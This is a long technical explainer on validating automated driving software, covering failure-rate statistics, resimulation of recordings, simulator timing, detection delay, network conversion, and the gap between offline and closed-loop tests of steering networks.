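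Whether one per 33,000 km is good enough depends on the harm. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken. In that example, unwanted braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. In a country where people drive 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 such collisions, the limit would be one unwanted braking per two million kilometres. The software would have to cover six million kilometres without any unwanted braking to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it meets this limit.

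The standard also allows for most unwanted brakings not causing a collision. If one in 50 caused one, the acceptable rate of unwanted braking would be one per 40,000 km, and the required distance would fall by 98 per cent, to 120,000 km. Any error in the one-in-50 estimate changes the required distance by the same factor, so the estimate needs its own evidence.

The chosen confidence has a smaller effect on the distance, but still a large one. The formula used by Betschinske and colleagues gives a distance of −ln(α)/A, where A is the acceptable rate and α is the chance that software with exactly that rate passes. ISO 21448 uses a confidence of 67 per cent in its example. By the formula, raising this to 99 per cent multiplies the distance by about 4.2, although the paper gives 4.6.

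Engineers can use the same recordings to estimate how often a rare failure happens by counting a more frequent event that comes before it. An emergency braking system might wrongly predict a collision 200 times in 100,000 km without braking, because each prediction disappears before the system acts. If one wrong prediction in 500 leads to braking, the expected rate is one unwanted braking per 250,000 km. Betschinske and colleagues see promise in this approach, but a ratio like one in 500 usually has to come from other data, such as drives with an earlier generation of sensors. Nobody has yet established how to show that the ratio is valid for the new system.

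*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the same arithmetic to estimate how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The death rate for human driving in the United States was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Similarly, when a language model is tested on stored conversations, the number of conversations limits how low a failure rate the test can measure.

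With resimulation, the manufacturer could record the miles once and replay them for every version of the software, but BMW's two million real kilometres are less than half a per cent of the distance required. Replay also cannot show whether the new software would cause deaths, because a fatal collision depends on what happens after the software acts, and the recording is no longer valid from that point. Replay can provide evidence about the rate of unwanted braking requests, but the manufacturer needs other evidence to connect that rate to injuries.

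### Frames and kilometres that are not independent

The 3/n limit assumes independent trials, but video frames are far from independent. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes 300 pictures of a pedestrian in a ten-second encounter. If her dark coat makes the detector miss her in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next, so the next frame adds little information.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation ρ. At 0, the results for two frames from the same encounter are unrelated, and at 1 they are always the same. With N frames in total and m frames per encounter, the number of independent frames that would carry the same information about the average is:

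N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 100 encounters of 300 frames each, with a correlation of 0.9 between frames from the same encounter, the effective sample size is 30,000 ÷ (1 + 299 × 0.9), or about 111. The 30,000 frames therefore provide little more information than one frame from each encounter would. Doubling the frame rate would still give about 111 if the correlation stayed the same, while recording another 100 encounters would give about 222.

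Ignoring the correlation makes a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose the detector is right in 94 per cent of the frames and the requirement is 93 per cent. Treating all 30,000 frames as independent gives a 95 per cent interval from 93.7 to 94.3 per cent, so the detector appears to pass. With 111 independent frames, the interval is about 90 to 98 per cent, which is too wide to tell whether the detector meets the requirement.

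Kilometres can be correlated too. A test fleet could collect 100,000 km by driving the same 50 km of motorway 2,000 times. If no bridge or sign on that route triggers unwanted braking, the result is strong evidence about that route but weak evidence about all others. Betschinske and colleagues therefore say engineers must justify their choice of routes as well as the total distance.

### Comparing two versions on the same scenes

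Resimulation is most useful for testing whether a new version is better than the old one. Both versions run on the same scenes, so engineers need to look only at those where one succeeds and the other fails.

Suppose there are 10,000 independent scenes. The old version failed on 500. The new version fixes 60 of these failures and adds 30 new ones, so it fails on 470. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 90 changed results would be as likely to be a new failure as a fix. The difference between fixes and new failures would then have a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5. The actual difference is 30, more than three times as large. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about twice in a thousand comparisons, so the gain is statistically clear.

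If each version had run on a different set of 10,000 scenes, the same failure rates of 5.0 and 4.7 per cent would have given almost no evidence of a difference, because the gap of 0.3 points would have been about the same size as its standard error. The engineers would have needed roughly ten times as many scenes to measure the difference as precisely as the paired test does. The paired test loses this advantage if the scenes are not independent, because sixty fixes in one tunnel may come from a single improvement to how the software handles that tunnel's lights.

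Engineers still need to examine the 30 new failures. If the fixed failures were late detections of parked cars, and one of the new failures is a child whom the software no longer detects, the manufacturer should not release the new version based on the average alone. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes a Waymo display that helps engineers compare versions. It shows the updated software's behaviour at a junction, with a dashed grey box marking the original car, which had wrongly stopped for a pedestrian. Engineers can see where the two versions start to behave differently, and they should judge the new behaviour after that point as a simulated result.

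### How repeated tuning uses up recordings

Suppose the first version of a braking system makes three unwanted braking requests in 100,000 km of recordings. The engineers find that three oddly shaped shadows caused them, and adjust the software until it ignores all three. They rerun the recordings and get no unwanted requests. By the 3/n limit, the rate should now be below one per 33,000 km.

That conclusion is wrong, because the engineers changed the software until these recordings produced no failures, and other roads have different shadows. If the change works only for the original three shadows, the failure rate on new roads is still about three per 100,000 km. If it works for shadows in general, the rate has fallen. The engineers cannot tell from the old recordings which is true.

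The same thing can happen without anyone studying individual failures. Software with a true rate of one unwanted braking per 33,000 km has a 5 per cent chance of completing a 100,000 km test without any. If a team tests 20 versions with this rate, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the team reports only the version that passed, readers can't tell that it was one of 20. Versions of the same software usually make similar errors, so the real chance would be lower than 64 per cent, but still above 5 per cent.

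In the road tests that Betschinske and colleagues describe, an unwanted braking ends the test as a failure. Depending on how severe the braking could be, the engineers must change the system and start again. They may not keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because that gives poor software another chance to pass by luck. A new road test covers new kilometres, while resimulation reuses the old recordings. The case for skipping a road test after each software change is therefore much weaker when the change was a response to those same recordings.

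Manufacturers can slow this loss by dividing their recordings before development starts. Developers use one part freely, and a separate team keeps the other for release decisions, as AMLAS recommends for test pictures. The recordings should be divided by route and drive, just as SMIRK's data was divided by the figures shown. The separate team should also limit what it reports back, because a pass or fail gives developers much less to tune against than a list of failed scenes. Even a pass or fail uses up some of the data's value if developers ask for it often enough.

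After developers have seen the failures in a recording, they can still use it in regression tests to check whether those failures have returned. To support a new claim about the failure rate on the road, the manufacturer needs recordings that it did not use to develop the software and that it made with the sensors it intends to sell.

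## Hardware and delay in a golf cart and an object detector

A manufacturer with new recordings from the right sensors may still replay them in a data centre, on processors that no car carries, and hold each frame until the software has finished the previous one. The test result then doesn't reflect the vehicle's hardware or the software's delay. Bloomfield and colleagues encountered both problems with the TIGARS project's test vehicle, a modified Yamaha golf cart intended as a taxi on private land.

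The cart's speed control used a neural network called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which detects people, vehicles and many other objects in camera images. A stereo camera used the difference between its two images to estimate how far away the objects were. A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, provided a separate estimate. The LiDAR was also the cart's safety monitor and could make it brake for an obstacle in the camera's blind spot.

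The team tested the cart early in its development. They took normal scenarios from the design specification, and scenarios for failures, performance limits and misuse from a safety analysis. They ran some on a simulated road and others in a test room with the real cart.

### A virtual road that ran too slowly

ViViD is a closed-loop simulation of a road. It generates camera and LiDAR data and sends them to the cart's driving software, which runs on a computer with no cart attached. Engineers can add cars and pedestrians to the road and inject faults into the sensor data.

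The LiDAR simulation was too slow to run in full, so the team kept only the data from the front 15 degrees on each side, which brought the running time close to the real system's. Bloomfield and colleagues justified the cut by saying that it did not affect any scenario they ran in ViViD. The cut is reasonable for a car straight ahead, but the same set-up could not support a claim about a pedestrian approaching from the side. Ryan and colleagues advise developers to justify any such adjustment before using the results in a safety case.

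Even on a very powerful computer, ViViD could process only about 57 seconds of real-time data per minute, and the lag accumulated. After one minute, the software would be about three seconds behind, in which time a cart driving at 4 metres per second would travel 12 metres. After ten minutes, it would be half a minute behind unless it skipped some of the data.

The length of each processing cycle also varied between tests, so the tests were not repeatable. The team tried to match the LiDAR and YOLO timestamps to the slowest input, but the overall lag remained. Only a simulator with strict real-time execution would have solved the problem, and that was impractical with off-the-shelf software.

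This affects regression testing most. If the cart stops in time with the old software and hits the obstacle with the new software, either the software change or the timing could be responsible. Repeating each scenario helps, but it takes many runs. Suppose the old version stops in time in nine runs out of ten and the new version in seven. If the two were equally good, four failures would still be split at least this unevenly between them more than half the time.

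### Why the same simulation gives different results

ViViD's problem is common. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) describes it in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator built on a game engine. Game engines are seldom deterministic, so the same inputs do not always produce the same run. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA can still behave differently with identical settings, and it tends to run slower than real time. One run of a few simulated minutes took over two hours.

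*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists causes including the physics engine, rounding, image rendering, and programs that run at the same time and finish in a different order. In a closed-loop simulation, a small difference can grow. If the software brakes one frame later, its next image is slightly different, and so is everything that follows.

Randomly generated traffic adds another source of variation. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, requested 40 pedestrians in CARLA and got about 27 on average, with a standard deviation of about three between resets. Engineers can fix the random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its traffic. They should also record how many pedestrians appeared, because CARLA does not log this by default.

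Engineers can remove the variation due to timing by pausing the simulated world until the software has computed its next command. But this also removes the delay, so a model that needs a second for each image seems as quick as one that needs a hundredth of a second. Engineers then have to add the delay back. Weng and Yun did this by keeping the previous command in force for a fixed time after the network had computed a new one.

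### What appeared only in the test room

In the test room, the real cart stood on rollers so its wheels could turn while it stayed in place. The team placed printed panels of a person or a car in front of it. The room was much smaller than a road, so the team reduced the cart's speed and the distances at which it was supposed to slow down or stop. With nothing ahead, the cart accelerated to its planned top speed and held that speed.

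The tests with a car ahead were almost impossible to run. The panel showed the back of a car surrounded by white space, and YOLO often labelled the whole panel a "bed". It also labelled some of the equipment in the room a "fridge". In many of the images YOLO also detected a car, but with lower confidence. The team suggested removing the white space, printing a road behind the car, or ignoring the "bed" label. Ignoring the label would let the tests continue, but it would adapt the software to a panel that the cart will never encounter on a road.

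The software also sometimes measured a stationary obstacle as too close when it was at a safe distance, and sent a brake command. The team then discovered an undocumented feature of the golf cart. After a single brake command, the cart had to stop completely before it could accelerate again, so one wrong measurement could halt it.

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that the cart should brake only after several brake signals in a row. This would filter out isolated errors but delay the response to real obstacles. If the software sent ten signals a second and the cart needed three in a row, braking would start 0.2 seconds later, and a cart travelling at 4 metres per second would cover another 80 centimetres.

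The safety monitor also failed. The LiDAR either missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or measured its distance poorly. The team moved the obstacle to where the LiDAR could detect it, and the cart braked. But according to the LiDAR log, the cart should have stopped much earlier, and the team had not found the reason by the time it published.

The misread panels, the full stop and the missed obstacles in the blind spot did not occur in ViViD. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute these problems to wrong assumptions about the equipment and its surroundings, not to the control algorithm, which was the focus of the virtual tests. A simulated cart brakes as its programmers expect, so more virtual runs would not have revealed the full stop.

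The test room also caused some of the failures. The "bed" label came from the design of the panel, and a real car on a real road might have caused no difficulty. The vision sensors had been fairly accurate at the distances in the cart's original specification, but their measurements varied widely once the team scaled everything down to fit the room. Distances to close objects also varied widely in ViViD, so the distance calculation itself needed improvement. The full stop is the clearest real fault because it comes from the cart and would occur anywhere.

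Bloomfield and colleagues give no failure rates for either environment, so their comparison shows what kinds of fault each one revealed but not how often those faults occur. They think a good simulator may be the better choice in some cases, because a test site that closely resembles the real surroundings is complex and expensive to build. But because both the software and the test environment were unproven, they were unsure whether to trust even the results that matched their expectations.

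### Scoring a detector when its answer arrives

The golf cart's developers had trouble with timing because their simulator was slow, whereas a test on stored images ignores timing. Researchers long reported a detector's accuracy and running time separately. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) combined the two in a single score called streaming accuracy.

The usual offline score compares the detector's output for each frame with the true objects in that frame, however long the detector took. Streaming accuracy compares the true objects in each frame with the latest output the detector had finished when the frame arrived. Each output stays in use until the detector finishes another.

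If a car crosses the camera's view at 15 metres per second and a detector takes 200 milliseconds to draw its box, the car moves 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres in that time. If the car is 4.5 metres long and the box fits it perfectly in the original image, the box and the car now share 1.5 of the 7.5 metres they cover together, an overlap of 0.2. Borg and colleagues required an overlap of 0.5 for a correct detection in SMIRK, so this output would count as one missed car and one false alarm, even though it was correct for the image the detector received. To keep the overlap at 0.5 or above, the car could move no more than 1.5 metres, so the detector would have to finish within 100 milliseconds.

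The box also gets older while it is in use. If the detector starts on a new frame immediately, its next output arrives another 200 milliseconds later. Just before then, the old box is 400 milliseconds out of date and the car has moved six metres, so the box no longer overlaps the car.

Li and colleagues tested this on 24 videos of city driving, totaling about 15,000 frames recorded at 30 frames a second. They measured accuracy as average precision, a standard score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. The table shows the results on one graphics processor of the time.

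| Method | Running time per frame | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, offline score | 700.5 ms | 38.0 |
| Same detector, streaming score | 700.5 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector on very small images | 36.4 ms | 5.5 |
| Best detector for the streaming score | 77.9 ms | 10.6 |
| With image preparation on the graphics processor | 56.7 ms | 12.0 |
| With better timing of which frames to process | 56.7 ms | 13.0 |
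| With predicted movement | 56.7 ms | 16.7 |
| With predicted movement and larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The most accurate detector lost more than four-fifths of its score because its bounding boxes were between 0.7 and 1.4 seconds old. The fast detector, which had to work on images shrunk to a fifth of their width and height, did no better and found almost no small objects. A medium-speed detector was the best choice, but nobody could have identified it from the offline scores alone.

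The largest improvement came from predicting movement. The software estimated each object's speed from earlier detections and moved its box to the object's predicted current position, which took less than two milliseconds. With this correction, a slower but more accurate detector became worthwhile. The detector also sometimes did better by waiting for the next frame than by starting on one that was about to go out of date. Li and colleagues also simulated an unlimited number of graphics processors, but the score rose only to 20.3, still far below 38.0.

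These figures are for 2020 hardware and detectors. Later detectors are faster but still have some delay. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) considers detectors that finish before the next frame arrives. The score still compares their output with that next frame, so at 30 frames a second the output is always one thirtieth of a second late. This fixed delay makes the task easier, because the detector only has to predict one frame ahead.

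Streaming accuracy is computed on recorded inputs, so it accounts for the detector's delay but not for how the vehicle's actions would change later inputs. A low score means that boxes were in the wrong place, but engineers need a closed-loop test to find out whether the vehicle would have hit anything.

### Delay in current driving and robot models

Faster processors have not solved the problem of delay, because models have become larger. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed driving models on one type of graphics processor. Conventional networks took 63 to 85 milliseconds to produce a plan. Newer models that combine vision with language, or that predict how a scene will develop, took half a second to four seconds.

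In a simple model of braking, delay adds directly to the stopping distance. Weng and Yun give the formula as

stopping distance = v² ÷ 2a + vL

where v is the speed, a the maximum braking and L the delay. A car at 15 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, and a delay of 200 milliseconds adds three.

The effect on driving can be much worse than three metres suggests, because a car that steers late also drifts out of its lane and then corrects too late. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the networks that Weng and Yun tested in CARLA completed 92 to 100 per cent of their routes. With 200 milliseconds, they completed 0 to 8 per cent and collided in at least 83 per cent of runs, though each configuration had only twelve runs. From 100 milliseconds upwards, the networks also issued commands less often, so delay alone did not cause the drop.

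Splitting the work between two models can shorten the delay. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a large model of the changing scene on one graphics processor, where each update took about 0.94 seconds. A smaller model on a second processor combined the latest update with current camera images, so each driving decision took about 0.11 seconds.

How much delay a car can tolerate depends partly on what it does while it waits. Huang and colleagues gave SimLingo, a model that takes about 600 milliseconds to run, a deadline of 500 milliseconds. Whenever the model was late, the simulated car repeated its last steering and speed command, and it collided on 80 to 90 per cent of routes. In another test, they froze the camera image for up to three seconds at a time but kept updating the model with the car's speed and position. Collisions stayed close to their normal rate, so old images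 did much less harm than old commands. Weng and Yun also kept old commands in force, which may partly explain why their networks failed at such short delays.

Variation in the delay matters too, so an average delay is not enough to describe a model's timing. According to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), driving scores rose by about 20 per cent when models produced 20 outputs a second instead of one. But one model did clearly worse with its real, uneven timing than at a fixed rate with the same average speed.

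Robot arms have a similar problem with moving objects. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated tasks in which the target moved at 10 centimetres per second. A delay of 100 milliseconds, during which the target moves one centimetre, reduced success from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent on one task and from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent on another. Part of the loss came from outdated images and part from the arm pausing while the model computed its next movements. Tasks that needed precise placement suffered more from outdated images, and those that needed continuous movement suffered more from the pauses.

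Delay does not always reduce success. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a robot completed nine or ten of its ten attempts at every delay up to two seconds. Wen and colleagues explain that if nothing else in the scene moves, a slow robot takes longer but can still finish the task. However, with only ten attempts at each delay, even ten successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

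Low speed can make a long delay tolerable on a real vehicle. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose AI models drove a Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a car park at no more than 3.5 metres per second. The car could keep moving while the model chose its next command, and in one test during development it moved 2.4 metres in that time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only one of four models to complete the 127-metre course, and it needed two attempts. Acting on outdated images was a common cause of failure.

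### Converting a network for its target device

Developers often train a network on large processors and then convert it to run fast enough on the vehicle's own computer. Conversion can change the network's outputs even if the training and the test images stay the same.

Lower numerical precision saves memory and time. A network may store each of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, in 32 bits during development and in 8 bits on the device. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 values about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. One such change is usually harmless, but the combined effect of thousands can lower the confidence of a pedestrian detection from 0.51 to below a threshold of 0.50.

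A different compiler can also change the result. The compiler translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, and may combine or reorder calculations. The order matters because computers round intermediate results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

Image preparation is easy to overlook because it happens before the network runs. The device may decode, resize or crop images differently from the software used in training. Cidon and colleagues found that differences in JPEG decoding alone changed some of a classifier's predictions on phones.

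Developers may also make images smaller to save time. When Weng and Yun reduced each dimension of the image to three-quarters of its original size, their networks ran significantly more red lights but stayed in lane about as well as before, probably because a distant traffic light covers few pixels. Huang and colleagues found that cutting off the edges of the image moved the planned path 2.2 to 5.7 times as far as shrinking the whole image did, when both methods discarded the same number of pixels.

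It is hard to measure how a conversion affects a robot's success with only a few trials. *vla.cpp* compares software and hardware setups for running robot models, some of which use different numerical precision. Success ranged from 12 to 15 out of 20 attempts. The 95 per cent intervals are about 39 to 78 per cent for the lowest result and 53 to 89 per cent for the highest, so the difference could easily be chance.

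Huang and colleagues got much clearer timing results when they moved five driving models from a laboratory computer to an electric van with the same type of graphics processor. The models used the same weights and reproduced their laboratory outputs on fixed test inputs, but their running times often changed, as the medians in the table show.

| Model | Laboratory | Van, model alone | Van, programs needed for driving | Van, display programs added |
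|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 947 ms | 947 ms | 976 ms | 1,133 ms |
| ReCogDrive | 513 ms | 627 ms | 741 ms | 1,334 ms |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 ms | 509 ms | 598 ms | 980 ms |
| WAM-Flow | 781 ms | 900 ms | 1,207 ms | 2,657 ms |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 959 ms | 1,337 ms | 2,014 ms | 4,531 ms |

The van needed a new plan within 1.2 seconds. All five models met this limit in the laboratory, but two missed it with the van's driving programs running. A third, ReCogDrive, missed it when the engineers also left open three display programs, which had nothing to do with driving but took up much of the computer's processor time.

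The model's running time was also only part of the delay. During later drives, DriveVA took about 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but 1.5 seconds passed between the camera image and the finished plan. Most of the difference came from preparing the images and sending data between programs. The van then followed each plan until the next one was ready, so the plan it was following was typically based on an image 2.26 seconds old. At 4 metres per second, the speed limit for the van on the main test route, it would travel about nine metres in that time.

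### Testing these losses by replay on the device

Engineers can test the effects of conversion cheaply by replaying recordings on the target device, either on a bench or in a parked vehicle. They run the original and converted networks on the same images, let each finish, and list every image on which the results differ. As with two software versions, this list matters more than the average. The images must be raw camera data, because images resized beforehand would hide any fault in the device's own image preparation.

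Replay can also measure running time and streaming accuracy if the recording plays at its original speed and the software skips frames when it falls behind. The device should also run every program it runs during a normal drive, since the van's display programs made such a difference. Li and colleagues found that uneven running times made their streaming results vary between runs, with a standard deviation of no more than 0.5 per cent. For hardware that does not exist yet, they calculated the score from assumed running times instead of measured ones.

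Engineers would do better to compare outputs separately from the timing test, because a real-time replay may skip different frames on each run. They would then not know whether a changed result came from the software or the timing, which was the golf cart team's difficulty.

A replay on the device still leaves out delays in the camera and the machinery. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports delays for a robot whose model took 61.6 milliseconds. The camera took 17.7 milliseconds to timestamp an image and another 32.8 to deliver it, and the robot took 15.3 milliseconds to begin moving after a command. The total was about 127 milliseconds, of which the model accounted for slightly less than half. A recording that starts when the computer receives the image includes none of the other delays.

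Replay also cannot show what a vehicle does with a late or wrong output, such as the golf cart's full stop after one brake command. Huang and colleagues had to drive their van, with a safety driver at the controls, to find out how much delay it could tolerate. On a 143-metre route with one turn, a fast model called LTF completed all its trips even when they delayed its plans by an extra second. When they added two seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips. DriveVA, which was late with every plan, failed on all five of its trips. ReCogDrive also failed on all five, but it had missed the time limit by only four milliseconds, so something else must have caused its failures.

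## Steering networks on recordings and in closed-loop simulation

Even a network that responds without delay can do well on recordings and then steer a car out of its lane, because its steering does not change what the recording shows next. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* by testing the same steering networks on recordings and in closed-loop simulation.

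### One road, two scores

The two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, came from a public competition held by the online school Udacity. Each takes images from a dashboard camera and returns a steering angle. Autumn first computes how the image has shifted between frames, while Chauffeur bases each angle on the last 100 images. Their developers trained them on 33,808 frames from a real drive, each labelled with the angle the human driver chose. Udacity's test video has another 5,614 frames at 20 a second, which is less than five minutes of sunny driving.

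The angles run from −1 to 1, and Ul Haq and colleagues took 1 to mean 25 degrees. They scored a recording of n images by the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |correct angle − network's angle|

On the real test video, the error was 0.034 for Autumn and 0.055 for Chauffeur, or about 0.9 and 1.4 degrees.

Ul Haq and colleagues used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, for their main comparison. They first checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. They could pair 92 of 100 simulated sunny drives with a stretch of the real video that had similar steering. Autumn's errors on the simulated and real images differed by less than 0.1 in 96.7 per cent of the pairs, and Chauffeur's did in 68.5 per cent. They concluded that simulated images were reliable enough. Their criterion is generous, because 0.1 is nearly three times Autumn's average error on the real video.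 But this has little effect on the main comparison, since both tests in it used simulated images.

The team then generated 50 random scenarios, which could include rain, snow and fog, and used each one for both a recorded-input test and a closed-loop simulation. For the recorded-input test, the simulator drove the car along the road and stored the images with the correct steering angles. The network's result was acceptable if its average error on these images was below 0.1, or 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop simulation, the network steered, and the simulator measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. The team capped this distance at 1.5 metres and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. A result below 0.7, or about one metre, was acceptable.

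The limit of 2.5 degrees was meant to match the limit of one metre. Ul Haq and colleagues took 2.7 seconds as a cautious reaction time for a driver, and a car at 30 km/h covers 22.5 metres in that time. If it travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, it ends up about one metre to the side.

### Failures that the recordings did not reveal

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, repeated the comparison with a third network, Komanda. They used 90 scenarios, chosen so that every pair of values for the simulator's 32 settings occurred at least once. The table shows the number of scenarios in which each network's result was acceptable.

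| Network and study | Scenarios | In both tests | Only on the recording | Only in closed loop | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, first study | 50 | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| Chauffeur, first study | 50 | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| Autumn, extended study | 90 | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur, extended study | 90 | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda, extended study | 90 | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 34 to 44 per cent of the scenarios in the first study and in 46 to 63 per cent in the second. In nearly all the disagreements, the recorded-input test gave an acceptable score but the network failed in closed loop. In the extended study, the networks strayed too far from the lane centre in 224 closed-loop runs, and the recorded-input test had given an acceptable score for 150 of these, or two-thirds.

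Large errors on a recording, by contrast, almost always came with a violation in closed loop. The summaries of both papers say "always". That is true of the first study, where all 48 large errors came with a violation, but in the extended study two of the 76 did not. Both exceptions were close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car had stayed within one metre only because the road was short.

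This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The networks failed in closed loop in 83 to 87 per cent of all runs, so a large error on a recording would often have preceded a failure even if the two were unrelated. In the first study, Autumn had only four acceptable closed-loop runs. Chance would put all four among its 26 scenarios with small errors about one time in fifteen. For Chauffeur's nine acceptable runs, that probability is about one in 800, so the evidence of a link is much stronger for that network. Over all 90 scenarios of the extended study, the rank correlation between the two scores was below 0.5 for every network.

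A closed-loop run could take up to half an hour, so the team also looked for conditions in which the quicker test would have been enough. It collected results for more than 700 scenarios and used a rule-learning program to predict from the simulator's settings whether the two tests would agree. The best rule predicted agreement for Chauffeur on straight roads surrounded by paved ground, and it was right in only 71 per cent of cases.

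The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests disagreed in 95 per cent of Autumn's scenarios, but the rule learned for Chauffeur predicted agreement and was right 55 per cent of the time. Chauffeur was already inaccurate on recordings of curves, so it often failed both tests there. Developers would have to work out separately for each network when they could skip the closed-loop test.

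### How small errors add up

In one scenario where the tests gave different results, the network's steering error was below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues explain that small errors accumulate in closed loop but not on a recording.

If a car's front wheels are turned by a small angle δ, then after s metres the car is about s²δ/2L to the side of a straight path, where L is the distance between the axles and δ is in radians. With 2.7 metres between the axles, a steady error of one degree moves the car 1.6 metres to the side over 22.5 metres of driving. A steady error of 2.5 degrees, the limit for an acceptable recording, moves it about four metres over the same distance.

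If the networks' outputs are front-wheel angles, the limit for recordings was therefore much more lenient than the one-metre limit, and some of the disagreement comes from that choice. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changed the counts but not their conclusion. To match one metre for a steady error, the limit would need to be about 0.6 degrees, which is less than either Autumn's or Chauffeur's average error on the real video. That limit would also reject a network whose errors to the left and right cancel out. No limit on the average error can suit both this kind of network and one with a steady error, because the average ignores direction.

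Suppose that a network errs with probability e at each step while it is on the correct path, and that each step off the path adds 1 to its error score. On a recording of T steps, every image shows the correct path whatever the network did before, so the expected score is eT.

In closed loop, suppose that the network never recovers from its first error. It is then off the path at step t if it has erred at any step up to t. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ, or roughly et while et is small. Adding up all the steps gives:

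expected cost ≈ e(1 + 2 + … + T) = eT(T + 1)/2 ≈ eT²/2

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected cost is 0.1 on the recording and about 5 in closed loop, fifty times as much. On a drive twice as long, the cost doubles on the recording and roughly quadruples in closed loop. The closed-loop growth eventually slows because the cost cannot exceed T. For 1,000 steps, the approximation gives 500, but the exact sum is about 368.

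Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total error of a learner imitating an expert can grow with the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proposes a remedy called DAgger. The network drives, an expert gives the right command for each situation it got into, and the network trains again with these examples added. In a racing game, networks trained this way steered better than those trained with earlier methods.

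The quadratic figure is too high for a network that can recover from its errors. If the network returns to the path within k steps of each error, the expected cost is at most about ekT, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. With k = 5 in the example above, the cost is 0.5 instead of 5. Recovery is possible in lane keeping because a car 20 centimetres off centre is still safe and its camera still shows both lane markings. But a network trained only on a careful driver's images has seen few examples of how to return from the edge of the lane, so developers often record some deliberate mistakes and corrections too. A test on recordings of good driving does not measure k, so developers cannot tell from it whether a network's cost will be closer to 0.5 or to 5.

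### Better recordings and better scores

The lenient limit and the choice of scenarios affect the results of Ul Haq and colleagues, but an earlier project found the same weak link between errors on recordings and driving performance. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks with different architectures, training data and settings, and asked whether those with smaller errors on recordings also drove better. They compared networks with one another, rather than comparing scenarios for each network as Ul Haq and colleagues did.

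The networks steered a car through towns in the CARLA simulator, among other vehicles and pedestrians, while an automated expert controlled the speed. Each evaluation had 25 trips to a given destination, and Codevilla and colleagues measured how many trips the network completed, how far it got, and how many kilometres it drove between infractions such as collisions.

Errors on recordings predicted driving performance poorly. Some networks with very low errors drove catastrophically, others with fairly high errors drove well, and two networks with identical errors could drive very differently. Codevilla and colleagues trained their networks on simulated images, while Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda were trained on real ones, so the weak relationship between errors on recordings and driving performance doesn't depend on the kind of training image.

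Codevilla and colleagues also found two ways to make recordings more informative. The first was to add images from cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. Most earlier work used only a forward-facing camera while an expert drove, and the link between results on recordings and driving in simulation was weakest for such recordings. Side cameras show roughly what a car would see after turning the wrong way, so they give some idea of how a network would respond to its own mistakes.

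The second was to change the score. One of the proposed measures adds up the steering errors over several steps before it ignores their direction:

cumulative error = average of |Σ (correct angle − network's angle) × speed|

Ten one-degree steering errors add up to zero if they alternate sides, but to ten degrees, multiplied by the speed, if they all go to the same side. The average absolute error is one degree in both cases. Codevilla and colleagues explain that uncorrelated errors may make a car sway slightly around the right path, but a prolonged bias to one side inevitably leads to a crash.

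The best of the new measures correlated with driving quality over 60 per cent better than the usual squared error, whose correlation was low. Even the cumulative error is calculated from images of the expert's drive, so it estimates how far the car would drift but not what the network would do once the car had drifted. Developers can use such a score to decide which networks to test first in closed loop, but it doesn't replace that test.

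Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella have since replicated and extended the comparison between tests on recordings and tests in closed-loop simulation in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*. They also examined whether closed-loop results carry over to a physical car.
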